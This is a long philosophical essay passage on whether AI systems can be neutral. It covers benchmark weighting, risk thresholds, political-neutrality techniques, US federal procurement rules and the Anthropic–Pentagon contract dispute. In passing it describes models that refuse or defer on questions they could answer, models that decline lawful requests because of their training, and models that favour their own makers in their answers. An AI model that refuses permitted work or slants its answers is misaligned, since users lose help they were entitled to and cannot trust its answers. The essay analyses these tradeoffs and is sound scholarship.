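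The third step is the most open to challenge. Some philosophers deny that having many dimensions makes things incomparable, and they could say that one page is more relevant even if nobody can tell which. Even if they are right, a search company's engineers would still have to choose weights without knowing the correct ones, so something other than relevance would influence the choice. The argument does not show that this influence must be a moral or political value. An engineer might choose the weights that make the program run fastest. Speed is a value by the broad definition used here, but choosing it reveals little about anyone's view of the good life.

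The choice of objective can have large effects even when nobody makes it for political reasons. *FairTargetSim* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulator in which the user defines a "good" employee by setting five sliders, for memory, processing speed, reasoning, attention and restraint. The user does this twice, and the simulator trains a hiring model for each definition on real people's cognitive test scores so that the user can compare the results. Gala and colleagues report that different settings often lead to major differences in the gender, age, education and nationality of the people selected. Most employers would call all five traits desirable, but they could still hire different people because they weight the traits differently.

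### Adding up a good life

Flourishing has several parts on most accounts, so it raises the same problem. Suppose a city can pay for only one of two AI programmes for teenagers. Programme X is an intensive tutor, and Programme Y combines lighter tutoring with help in finding clubs and part-time work. The city expects the following results on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | Achievement | Relationships | Security |
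|---|---|---|---|
| Programme X | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Programme Y | 6 | 6 | 5.5 |

The most familiar way to combine these scores is the arithmetic mean, which adds them and divides by three. X gets 18 ÷ 3 = 6.00 and Y gets 17.5 ÷ 3 = 5.83, so X wins. The geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root. X gets the cube root of 180, which is 5.65, and Y gets the cube root of 198, which is 5.83, so Y wins even though the teenagers' lives are the same in both calculations.

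With the arithmetic mean, an extra point of achievement always makes up for a lost point in relationships, whereas with the geometric mean, a point is worth more where the score is low. For a teenager in Programme X, one more point in relationships would raise the geometric mean more than twice as much as one more point in achievement, because the relationships score of 4 is less than half the achievement score of 9. Somebody who thinks great success can compensate for loneliness has a reason to prefer the arithmetic mean, and somebody who thinks a good life needs at least a little of everything has a reason to prefer the geometric mean.

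Keeping the arithmetic mean is still a choice, because it gives all three results equal weight. If relationships and security count equally, X wins when achievement gets more than about 29% of the total weight, and Y wins below that. The geometric mean also depends on where the scale starts. If the city recorded the same results on a scale from 10 to 20, X would have 19, 14 and 15, and would win by 15.86 to 15.83. To defend using the geometric mean, the city therefore also has to defend where it puts zero on the scale.

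The city could let teenagers set the weights, just as a searcher's purpose can settle what is relevant. That would work for a sixteen-year-old who knows she wants to be an engineer, but many are more like the child who is curious about hurricanes, and the city has to choose one programme for all of them. A lottery would not help much either, because the city would have to decide how to run the draw. If three of the programmes on offer resembled X and one resembled Y, drawing among the programmes would favour achievement by three to one, while drawing between the two types would favour neither. The problem would disappear only if someone offered a programme that scored 9, 6 and 5.5, which would be at least as good as both X and Y on everything.

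*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which tests how well language models' answers support a good life. It scores 28 models on seven dimensions, using 1,229 questions, and combines the seven scores with a geometric mean so that strength in one dimension cannot hide weakness in another. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 72 out of 100 overall, with 88 for finances and 43 for faith.

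The choice of mean changed the order of some models. GPT-3.5 Turbo beat Mistral Small 3 by 55.6 to 55.3 on the geometric mean, as calculated from the published scores for each dimension. On the arithmetic mean, it would have lost by 57.1 to 57.9. Mistral's model was better on finances, happiness and health, but it scored 44 on character, against 66 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The gaps are too small to justify choosing one model over the other, but they show that what happens in the X and Y example can also happen with real models.

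The list of dimensions affected the scores more. Six of the seven come from a framework by Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. He regards religious community as a path to flourishing but not one of its main components. The benchmark's makers added faith and spirituality as a seventh dimension, citing research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. Gloo, the company that directed the work, provides technology to churches and ministries. Without the faith dimension, o3 would have scored about 78 instead of 72.

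The minimum score of zero also involves a judgement. The benchmark's language-model judges can give a harmful answer a negative score, which the formula raises to zero. According to Hilliard and colleagues, an answer that is useless because it defers or does not respond also gets the minimum. "See a doctor" and dangerous advice can therefore get the same score, though they are not equally bad for a frightened person asking about a lump. However, a benchmark that rewarded caution too much would favour models that never help anyone.

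Convenience also played a part, as it did at CarCorp. Hilliard and colleagues write that their mix of questions mainly reflects what existing datasets offered. For example, multiple-choice philosophy questions help measure whether a model supports meaning and purpose. A model could presumably answer these well and still be little help to someone who has just retired and feels lost.

Later editions kept the geometric mean, and Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* (2025) cut the questions to 807. The company also added a version that judges answers on the same seven dimensions from a Christian point of view. Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative Insights Report* (2026) compares 36 models on both versions. GPT-5.5 Pro was one of four models that led the general version with scores of 83 or 84, but it scored 70 on the Christian version, where GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.2 led with 78. Average scores on the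 Christian version were 30 points lower for faith but only 6 points lower for health, so people with different religious views can apparently agree fairly well on what makes a good answer to a medical question.

A model's score on the Christian version also doesn't reliably indicate where it was made. The Star's *China’s Qwen and DeepSeek edge out US AI models* (2025) reports that models from Alibaba and DeepSeek made the top six in December 2025, ahead of many American ones. DeepSeek's result may be partly due to Gloo, because that round included a version of DeepSeek's R1 model with Gloo's guardrails.

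*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) lets contributors add, merge or revise the areas of life it covers, partly because ideas of flourishing vary across cultures. This makes omissions easier to correct, but anyone who wants a single score still has to choose how much weight to give each area.

### Where to draw the line

Before a score can be used, someone has to decide what level calls for action. Phillips-Brown gives the example of software that sorts foster children by their risk of abuse if they return to their families. He asks whether a risk has to reach 10%, 20%, 21% or 50% to count as high. The aim of identifying children at high risk does not determine that threshold.

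Decision theory gives a rule, provided that somebody can say how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that a child would suffer abuse at home. If the agency keeps the child in care and the home was safe, it has raised a false alarm, at a cost of *F*. If it sends the child home and abuse follows, it has missed a danger, at a cost of *M*. Correct decisions cost nothing in this simple version. The expected costs are then:

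- keeping the child in care: (1 − *p*) × *F*
- sending the child home: *p* × *M*

Keeping the child in care has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*) × *F* is less than *p* × *M*. Adding *p* × *F* to both sides gives *F* < *p* × (*F* + *M*), so the agency should act when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The threshold is the weight given to a false alarm divided by the sum of the weights given to a false alarm and a miss. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. If they are equally bad, it is 0.5. Only the ratio matters, so the agency has to say how much worse one mistake is than the other, but it does not have to put a price on a child's suffering.

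We can also use the rule to infer from a threshold how much worse a miss is taken to be than a false alarm. A threshold of 10% makes sense if a miss is nine times as bad, and a threshold of 21% if it is about 3.8 times as bad. An official who picked 20% because it is a round number acted as if leaving a child with an abusive family is four times as bad as keeping a child from a safe one. That official may never have thought about the ratio, so a threshold is better evidence of what a system does than of what its designers believe.

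A hospital with places in a programme for only 3% of its patients cannot enrol everyone whose risk exceeds 20%, so it enrols those with the highest risk scores. Its judgement about how harmful different mistakes are then affects how many places it pays for.

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued more generally that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science, not only when they choose what to study. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner held that the worse a mistake would be, the stronger the evidence must be. For example, people should demand more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Phillips-Brown notes that his own argument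 has the same structure but concerns relevance instead of truth.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and leave the decision to the people who have to act. One hypothesis can bear on many decisions with very different consequences, so no single threshold would suit all of them. In foster care, the software would report a 15% risk, and the agency, a judge or the public would decide whether that is too high.

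Rudner anticipated this kind of reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has to accept that the probability is right, so the question of how much evidence is enough comes back. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that being 15% confident of something is different from accepting a second hypothesis about one's confidence. That seems a fair answer for an ideal reasoner, but people who build software also have to decide when they have collected enough data and tested the model enough, and both decisions depend partly on how bad it would be to be wrong.

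The hospital in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues already divided the work roughly as Jeffrey recommends. The company supplied a risk score and did not decide who got care. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration, and doctors received background information on those above the 55th and a prompt to consider them for the programme. The doctors' judgement made little difference to the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were black, compared with an estimated 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. Jeffrey's proposal has the advantage of letting the people who bear the consequences of a decision set their own threshold. But someone must first choose what to predict, and at this hospital the software's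 makers had already chosen the cost of care.

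## Can AI be neutral in a narrower sense?

Every use of AI involves values, because somebody has to choose a task, an objective and a cut-off. A sceptic can accept this and still call it trivial, since choosing a screwdriver involves values too. The claim is equally true of a hospital's risk score and a spellchecker, so it gives no reason to worry about one more than the other. Pitt made much the same complaint about the engineers and their concrete ceiling.

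The sceptic is right about the general statement. But uses of AI differ a lot in where values enter and how much they change the result, and claims about those differences are not trivial. Checking a mathematical proof and forecasting a hurricane's track seem about as neutral as any use.

### Proofs and hurricanes

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms and the earlier steps. People's values affect which theorem they try to prove. Somebody also has to translate the theorem into the checker's language, and a bad translation can lead the program to verify something nobody meant to prove. People can also choose different rules, since a minority of mathematicians don't accept that a statement is true merely because its denial leads to a contradiction. But once people have fixed the theorem and the rules, whether the proof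 is correct doesn't depend on anyone's values, and a working checker gives the same result no matter who runs it.

A hurricane forecast is slightly less neutral, because a weather service has chosen to spend its computing power on hurricanes rather than heatwaves. But if it predicts where the storm's centre will be in 48 hours, anyone can later measure how far off it was, and the result won't depend on their politics.

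Choosing between two forecasting models is harder. Suppose Model A's forecasts are off by an average of 50 km one day ahead and 300 km five days ahead, while Model B's are off by 60 km and 270 km. Accuracy alone does not determine which is better, because a port that needs one day to close would prefer A, while a hospital that needs several days to move its patients would prefer B. Deciding whether to order an evacuation involves values even more directly, because officials, like the foster-care agency, have to weigh a false alarm against a missed danger.

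So the sceptic's objection works against the general claim that AI involves values, but not against a specific claim like "this hospital's software ranks black patients too low because it predicts cost". New York's regulators could act on that specific claim, and the company could change what the software predicts.

### Overriding an aim and supplementing it

Phillips-Brown addresses a similar worry about bias. If no search engine can be neutral, every search engine is biased in some sense, and it is unclear what people are complaining about when they call one biased. He answers by distinguishing two ways a value from outside a system's aim can affect its results.

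An outside value *overrides* the aim if it makes the system's result worse by the aim's own standard. Foundem, a British price-comparison site that Adam and Shivaun Raff started in 2005, fell from the top three Google results to the 70s when Google changed its algorithm in June 2006. It stayed near the top on Yahoo's and Microsoft's search engines. The Raffs were the first plaintiffs in a case that ended with the European Union fining Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service. The EU charged Google with ranking its own pages above more relevant ones, so that its financial interests overrode relevance.

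An outside value *supplements* the aim if it only settles what the aim leaves open. If two pages are incomparable in relevance and Google puts its own first, its financial interests supplement relevance. A weather service supplements accuracy if it picks Model B because hospitals need the time. But a hurricane forecaster overrides accuracy by moving the predicted track towards a city because its residents are slow to leave.

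Relevance often doesn't settle which of two pages should rank higher, so some outside value has to supplement it. Phillips-Brown therefore thinks people should dismiss the complaint that outside values supplement an aim at all, but take seriously complaints about which values do so. A search engine doesn't have to override relevance, though, so people can object to the overriding itself as well as to the values behind it.

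He also argues that neutrality is neither good nor bad in itself. A search engine that blocks child pornography overrides relevance for the people searching for it, and is right to do so. Google also overrode relevance when it favoured its own shops, which the EU thought unfair. But the same practice might be fair if forty search engines each had less than 3% of the market and openly favoured their own products, because users could easily switch. Supplementing can also be good or bad. When someone searches for "suicide", pages about methods and pages that try to dissuade the searcher may be incomparable in relevance, and a company can decide to put the dissuading pages first.

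Neutrality can still be valuable. A proof checker would be useless if it let anything override correctness, because almost nothing in mathematics is worth sacrificing correctness for. But a child's safety matters more than the relevance of search results, so a search engine has reasons to depart from its aim that a proof checker lacks.

Phillips-Brown uses *global neutrality* to mean the absence of every outside value. He thinks it is usually out of reach, but that many algorithms can have *local neutrality*, the absence of particular outside values. For example, a search company can keep party politics out of its rankings. If it still gives a lot of weight to how prominent a topic is, pages about a little-known party will rank low, which helps keep the party little known. The party's members have some grounds for complaint, because the company could equally well have given prominence less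 weight. If another party's pages are less relevant under every possible weighting, its members have no such grounds.

The company can therefore truthfully say it did not try to favour anyone, but that does not answer the first party's complaint. Local neutrality is close to what Patten calls neutrality of intention, and it has the same weakness.

### When the user supplies the aim

A general-purpose language model has no obvious task of its own. One person uses it to write a eulogy and another to fix a spreadsheet. The model can therefore seem neutral, with each user supplying both the aim and the values.

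Justice Clarence Thomas raised a similar idea in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a 2023 US Supreme Court case about YouTube's recommendation of videos from the terrorist group ISIS. As Phillips-Brown reports, Thomas asked whether an algorithm is neutral if it treats people interested in ISIS videos the same way it treats people interested in pilaf from Uzbekistan. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that she would not call an algorithm neutral if a company helped ISIS design it to find recruits. The justices' standards were compatible, because both assumed that the system's aim is to serve the user's interests. The company in Sotomayor's example puts the interests of ISIS first.

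The proposal is right about some requests. If a user asks a model to sort a list of names alphabetically, the instruction determines the answer, and any mistake is easy to see. But most requests leave much of the answer unspecified. Someone who asks for 200 words on rent control has not said which arguments to include, so the model's training determines that. The user may have no view on which arguments belong, and may not notice that a choice was made.

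Makers also add limits the user did not ask for. Phillips-Brown mentions copy machines that refuse to copy banknotes. These machines are not neutral, because protecting the currency overrides the user's aim of copying, though few people mind. The maker's interests can interfere too, as in the models that Finke and Casper found gentler on their own makers.

Finally, serving the user is an aim that somebody chose. Phillips-Brown notes that a system can be perfectly neutral relative to its aim even when the aim favours some groups or ways of life. A service that always shows people what interests them most does little for someone who wants to spend less time online. The user of a general-purpose model typically chooses the topic and sometimes the side to take, but the maker sets the defaults, which matter most to users who give the shortest instructions.

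### Can a model be politically neutral?

Politics is where people most often demand local neutrality from AI. Fisher and colleagues argue that even this is impossible, for several reasons:

- Every answer on a political topic takes some kind of position, and the ideal of neutrality itself favours tolerance and civility.
- The middle of the political spectrum is not a neutral point, because moderate views are political views too.
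- Saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger.
- People choose the training data and rate the answers, and they have biases that they may not notice.
- Language models produce partly random outputs, so a model that is balanced on average can still give a slanted answer.

The first three arguments are the strongest, because they would hold even with perfect engineering. The fourth describes current methods, and the last concerns reliability, which engineers can improve. The first three show that no answer is neutral by every standard, but not that every answer is equally partisan. Fisher and colleagues also acknowledge the view that one form of neutrality is possible, which is to avoid justifying political principles by claiming that one idea of the good life is superior. This neutrality still rests on values such as tolerance.

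Their practical proposal relies on a remark by the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote in 1986 that neutrality can be a matter of degree. No room is completely silent, but a library is still quieter than a pub. Fisher and colleagues describe eight ways to approximate political neutrality:

| Where it applies | Technique | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | It frustrates users, and refusing only one side's questions creates a new bias |
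| One answer | Avoidance | The model gives related information instead | The user may be confused, or take a stated fact as an endorsement |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Somebody has to decide what is reasonable, and weak views may look as credible as strong ones |
| One answer | Output transparency | The model gives a slanted answer and labels it | The slant can still influence people |
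| One system | Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and comparable topics alike | Answers fit individual users less well |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's politics | It can reinforce what users already believe |
| One system | System transparency | The maker publishes the model's leanings | The leanings remain |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different leanings | Contradictory answers confuse people, and some groups can't afford to build a model |

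Fisher and colleagues rate each technique on utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, meaning the user's control over what information they get. No technique does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, falling short only on user agency. None of the techniques they rate as safe fully preserves the user's control.

The table also shows a difficulty with Raz's point, because the eight techniques do not lie on a single scale the way degrees of loudness do. Uniform neutrality requires giving a socialist and a conservative the same answer, while reflective neutrality requires giving them different ones. The same change can therefore make a model more neutral by one standard and less neutral by the other, so it makes sense to speak of degrees of neutrality only after someone has picked a standard.

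Fisher and colleagues then wrote 150 questions about political opinions, worded each in 20 different ways, and checked whether models presented several reasonable views. GPT-4o did so 99.3% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.3 took a side without saying so in 8.1% of its answers, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 20.8%. R1 also answered 83% of a set of harmful political questions that the researchers thought a model should refuse, while GPT-4o refused them all. If a neutral model is one that simply serves the user's aim, R1 was more neutral than GPT-4o on those questions.

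The researchers wanted direct answers on some subjects, not balanced ones. They turned articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 48 questions and counted a direct answer as correct. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on 68.8% of these questions and avoided another 16.7%, so most of its responses did not count as correct. Most people would probably agree that a model need not give both sides on slavery. But the test measures neutrality within limits that the researchers set, and a government that disputes some of those rights would set different limits.

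The figures also have technical weaknesses. GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own, and people checked only 15 answers per set of questions, with 75% agreement. All four models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how even-handed the models of late 2026 are.

### "Ideological neutrality" in American government contracts

The Trump administration's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), or Executive Order 14319, allows US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The first requires models to answer accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The second requires them to be nonpartisan and not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements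 unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

Part of the order concerns clear cases of one value overriding another. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers and Vikings, when users asked for pictures. If those users wanted accurate pictures, diversity overrode accuracy. A company can fix that without being neutral about everything.

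But the order's definition of DEI also covers the "incorporation" of concepts like unconscious bias and systemic racism. Suppose a health official asks a model why black patients cost less to treat than equally ill white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues gave several reasons, including how doctors perceive black patients. A model that repeats this may be truthful and still use a concept that the order treats as ideology. The official could point out that the order forbids manipulating answers but doesn't forbid mentioning theories. But a supplier with a large contract at stake may prefer a model that avoids the subject.

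The order itself is also hard to call neutral because it names a single dogma. According to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI*, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had said the order was mainly aimed at DEI. By Patten's test of intention, a policy that officials adopt to hinder one set of ideas is not neutral. A defender could reply that "such as" leaves room for other dogmas, so a model that slanted its answers towards nationalism would break the rule too. That is a fair reading of the text, but the rule would be neutral in practice only if officials also enforced it against views they like.

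In December 2025, the White House's budget office issued memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which told agencies how to apply the order. The memo repeats the rule against ideological dogmas but leaves out the example of DEI. It relies mostly on paperwork from suppliers, who must provide an acceptable use policy, summaries of how the model works, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. For some uses, agencies can also ask for the model's standing instructions, its content filters and the results of bias tests, but they should, where practicable, avoid demanding its weights (the numbers that training produces).

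This is close to what Fisher and colleagues call system transparency. The order lets suppliers meet its requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions. In practice, the rule is therefore closer to a ban on hidden ideology than to a requirement of neutrality. It is much easier to satisfy than neutrality would be, because a company can list its instructions to a model more easily than it can prove that they favour nobody.

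Vought also notes in his memo that neutrality matters more in some uses than in others. For a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, he expects that truth-seeking will probably matter more than ideological neutrality. Such a tool is more like the hurricane forecast than the essay on rent control.

### How agencies applied the rule in 2026

The memo gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and agencies have interpreted neutrality differently. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a contract clause under which a model may not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. Read literally, the clause protects the viewpoint that the moon landings were fake. But it also requires factual answers, so somebody has to decide which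 viewpoints the evidence has ruled out. Reasonable pluralism has the same problem, because somebody has to decide which views are reasonable.

Suppliers to the department must test for bias, where feasible with "prompt pairs", which are requests that differ only in one detail, such as the party they mention. If a supplier fails to correct a serious breach, the department can withhold payment or end the contract. Prompt pairs are a good way to check whether a model treats Republicans and Democrats alike, but they would not reveal a bias against a party that nobody thought to include, or a slant that affects both requests equally. In its letter, the department also tells officials to prioritise AI tools developed in America, so it is asking for neutrality between parties and ideas, not between countries.

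The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, changed its position several times. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released in March, again named DEI as a dogma. It also prohibited foreign AI and gave the government the right to use a supplier's system for "any lawful Government purpose". According to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), companies objected strongly, and the revised draft in June dropped the reference to DEI and limited the government's licence to the purposes of each contract. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still had serious objections to the revision, and that the disputed terms included the "unbiased AI principles".

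The final clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared from the clause, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgements. Suppliers must instead make reasonable efforts to have their models answer factual questions accurately. But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. Because the clause no longer defines ideology, the test depends more on the judgement of whoever runs it.

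The Pentagon took the opposite approach in the same week. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October that calls compliance with both principles mandatory and provides contract language that each part of the department can adapt. The same model could therefore have to meet a rule on ideological neutrality under one federal contract but only a rule on accuracy under another, although both contracts are based on the same executive order.

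### Is a supplier without limits neutral?

The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic concerns neutrality about what AI is used for, rather than neutrality about opinions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the dispute's history from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused. In early March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

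The courts have disagreed so far. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion 2–1. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with a California federal court's decision on a parallel designation. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

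None of this settles whether "any lawful use" is a neutral contract term. Anthropic's limits are not neutral about purposes. If an officer wants Claude to run an autonomous weapon and the contract forbids it, the supplier's values override the buyer's aim, as they do when a copy machine refuses to copy banknotes. The limits could still be neutral between political parties, since they would bind a Democratic administration as much as a Republican one. And if Phillips-Brown is right, calling the limits non-neutral is not by itself an objection to them.

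A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" has a kind of local neutrality, because its own views about warfare no longer affect which lawful tasks the military may give the model. But it achieves this by deferring to the buyer and to the legislators who decided what is lawful, so the tasks still reflect their values.

There are good reasons for a supplier to defer to elected officials, who, unlike company executives, answer to voters and courts. A supplier that could veto military operations would hold a power that nobody had voted to give it. There are also reasons against deferring. Laws can lag behind technology, and a form of surveillance may be lawful only because it was impractical when legislators last considered it. A supplier may also know better than the buyer how often its system fails. Both sets of reasons concern who should decide about weapons and surveillance, and calling either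 position neutral doesn't settle that question.

A company also has to choose whom to defer to. If it offered "any lawful use" to every government, it would be neutral between them, and its models would do whatever each country's laws allowed. Offering it only to the US government would not be neutral, because the company would be taking that government's side. Most people who defend the Pentagon's term presumably want this second arrangement, which is reasonable to want from an American defence supplier.

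A supplier's signature is weak evidence of what it values, because a company that accepts the term may agree with it or may just want to keep the contract. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic told the court that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

The contract may not remove every limit either. GSA's March draft said a system must not refuse tasks because of its supplier's discretionary policies, but also that this did not require anyone to retrain the model. Under such a clause, a supplier could drop all its written restrictions and still deliver a model that declines some lawful requests because it learned to do so in training.

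## What do American and Chinese sources mean by a flourishing life?

A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" lets its customers, who need some idea of what is worth doing, decide what AI is for. American officials say AI should promote "human flourishing", and Chinese officials say it should be "people-centred". But Americans disagree with each other about what makes a life go well and who gets to judge, and so do Chinese writers.

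Companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners, bring out these differences because people choose them freely and may still end up worse off. Suppose a widower of 75 talks to one for two hours every evening and says it makes him happier. Some people would call that a success on his word alone, while others would first ask whether he still sees his daughter.

### The American dispute over who decides

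The Declaration of Independence of 1776 lists "the pursuit of Happiness" among people's rights but does not define happiness. Liberals generally think people should decide for themselves what happiness is. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls suspects that the man may be neurotic, but concludes that if he enjoys nothing else and cannot change, a good life for him centres on counting grass. Rawls therefore wants the state to secure a fair share of what is useful in nearly any life, such as liberties, opportunities, income and the conditions for self-respect, rather than rank ways of life.

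Three Supreme Court justices expressed the liberal view in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a 1992 abortion case, when they wrote that liberty includes "the right to define one's own concept of existence, of meaning, of the universe." The court overruled *Casey* in 2022, but many Americans still hold this view.

On this view, the widower is the best judge of how to spend his evenings. The chatbot would fail him if it deceived him or manipulated him into staying when he wanted to stop. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Oxford and elsewhere, apply a similar idea to AI design in *Positive Alignment* (2026). They want AI to support many kinds of flourishing in a "user-authored" way. But if the widower only types "I'm bored", the makers' defaults determine whether the chatbot tells him a joke or encourages him to ring his daughter.

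Other Americans think that people can be wrong about their own good. Aristotle held that happiness is the exercise of the virtues over a whole life, so a person can feel content and still live badly. Domino Theory, an online magazine about Asia, traces "human flourishing" from Aristotle through Thomas Aquinas, who thought that complete happiness lay in union with God and that just laws lead people towards virtue. Adrian Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, continues this tradition and regards promoting morality as a core function of government. In a 2020 essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that the courts should reject the sentence from *Casey* and have it "stamped as abominable". Rawls also taught at Harvard, yet he and Vermeule disagree about who should decide what a good life is at least as much as philosophers from different countries usually do.

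### An American conservative account of AI

Joel Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, has applied the conservative view to AI in detail. The institute is a think tank that has supplied staff and ideas to Trump's second administration. *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI* (Thayer, 2026) describes flourishing as the free use of a person's natural powers to pursue goods such as truth, love, beauty, community and justice. Thayer argues that Americans pursue these goods mainly in the family, the church, the neighbourhood and the nation. He derives all four communities from the First Amendment, which is a stretch because the amendment covers religion, speech, the press, assembly and petition but never mentions the family. He has better support in Aristotle's account of how households grow into villages and cities, and in Psalm 127, which calls children a heritage from God.

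Thayer wants AI to diagnose cancer earlier so that grandparents see more of their grandchildren, to lower grocery bills through precision farming, and to help translate the Bible. Speakers of about 2,660 languages still lacked adequate access to Christian scripture in mid-2025. He thinks AI fails when it replaces the people it should bring together, flatters users to keep them on a platform, or puts parents out of work.

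Thayer is closer to Rawls than to Vermeule on who decides what a good life is. He writes that the state's purpose is "not to dictate the substance of a good life" but to protect the conditions for pursuing one. He wants to protect those conditions through age checks, competition law and parental oversight of AI companions. But he also says that AI must encourage religious communities, which an atheist could reasonably see as favouring one kind of good life.

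His evidence for doing so includes the Global Flourishing Study, a survey of 202,898 people in 22 countries. People who attended religious services at least weekly averaged 7.67 on its flourishing scale, compared with 6.86 for those who never went. This is a correlation, and healthy, sociable people may find it easier to attend. A liberal could also accept that attendance makes people flourish and still deny that AI policy should steer people toward religious services.

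Thayer also takes both sides on whether technology is neutral. He writes early in the paper that AI, like any tool, gets its value from the ends it serves. Later he says that AI already reflects its developers' ranking of goods, even in behaviour they did not intend. His case for regulation depends on the second claim.

Not all conservatives share his confidence that policy can direct AI to good ends. An essay in the magazine Compact argues that humanlike AI, as companies already deploy it, threatens things conservatives value, including the work ethic and personal responsibility. It describes the cult of the new as the closest thing Americans still have to a civic religion. *The American Covenant's Answer to AI*, published in First Things, treats AI as a test of a moral covenant that binds the nation, with labour and the family at stake.

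### Growth as the source of other goods

Thayer's main opponents are technologists who expect AI to improve lives by making people richer and speeding up discovery. He quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who expects "enormous" gains in quality of life from faster science and higher productivity. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that "everything good is downstream of growth". He sees delay as the great failure, and calls it a form of murder to prevent an AI that would have saved lives.

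Thayer replies that efficiency is only an instrumental good, worth having for the sake of something else. Andreessen could agree, since "downstream" implies that growth produces good things, not that it is the best of them. He also says he concentrates on material abundance because it gives people more choice about how to live. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether growth reliably brings the other goods, which is an empirical question. The widower's subscription adds to national income and a phone call from his daughter adds almost nothing, so in his case growth and companionship could move in opposite directions. But growth also pays for the medicine that keeps him alive.

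Technologists also differ among themselves. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. But he also writes that meaning comes mostly from relationships rather than economic work, a view similar to Thayer's. Schwarz (2024), who runs the Archbridge Institute, a think tank, argues in *Fortune* that language models can strengthen the American Dream by increasing social mobility and reducing inequality.

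Thayer sometimes makes his opponents sound stranger than his evidence supports. In the Washington Examiner's *AI must serve human flourishing* (2026), he says Altman believes AI will let people abandon their bodies. In the remark Thayer quotes in his longer paper, Altman only predicts that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain–machine interfaces will happen, which doesn't show that he wants them to.

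### VanderWeele's six domains

VanderWeele, whose framework underlies most of the Flourishing AI Benchmark, tries to describe flourishing in terms that people with different beliefs can accept. *Flourishing Considerations for AI* (VanderWeele and Teubner, 2026) defines it as a state in which every aspect of a person's life is good, including their surroundings, though nobody reaches this state completely. The paper divides flourishing into six domains: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Financial security matters as a means to the other five, which are ends in themselves. A short questionnaire has two questions about each domain.

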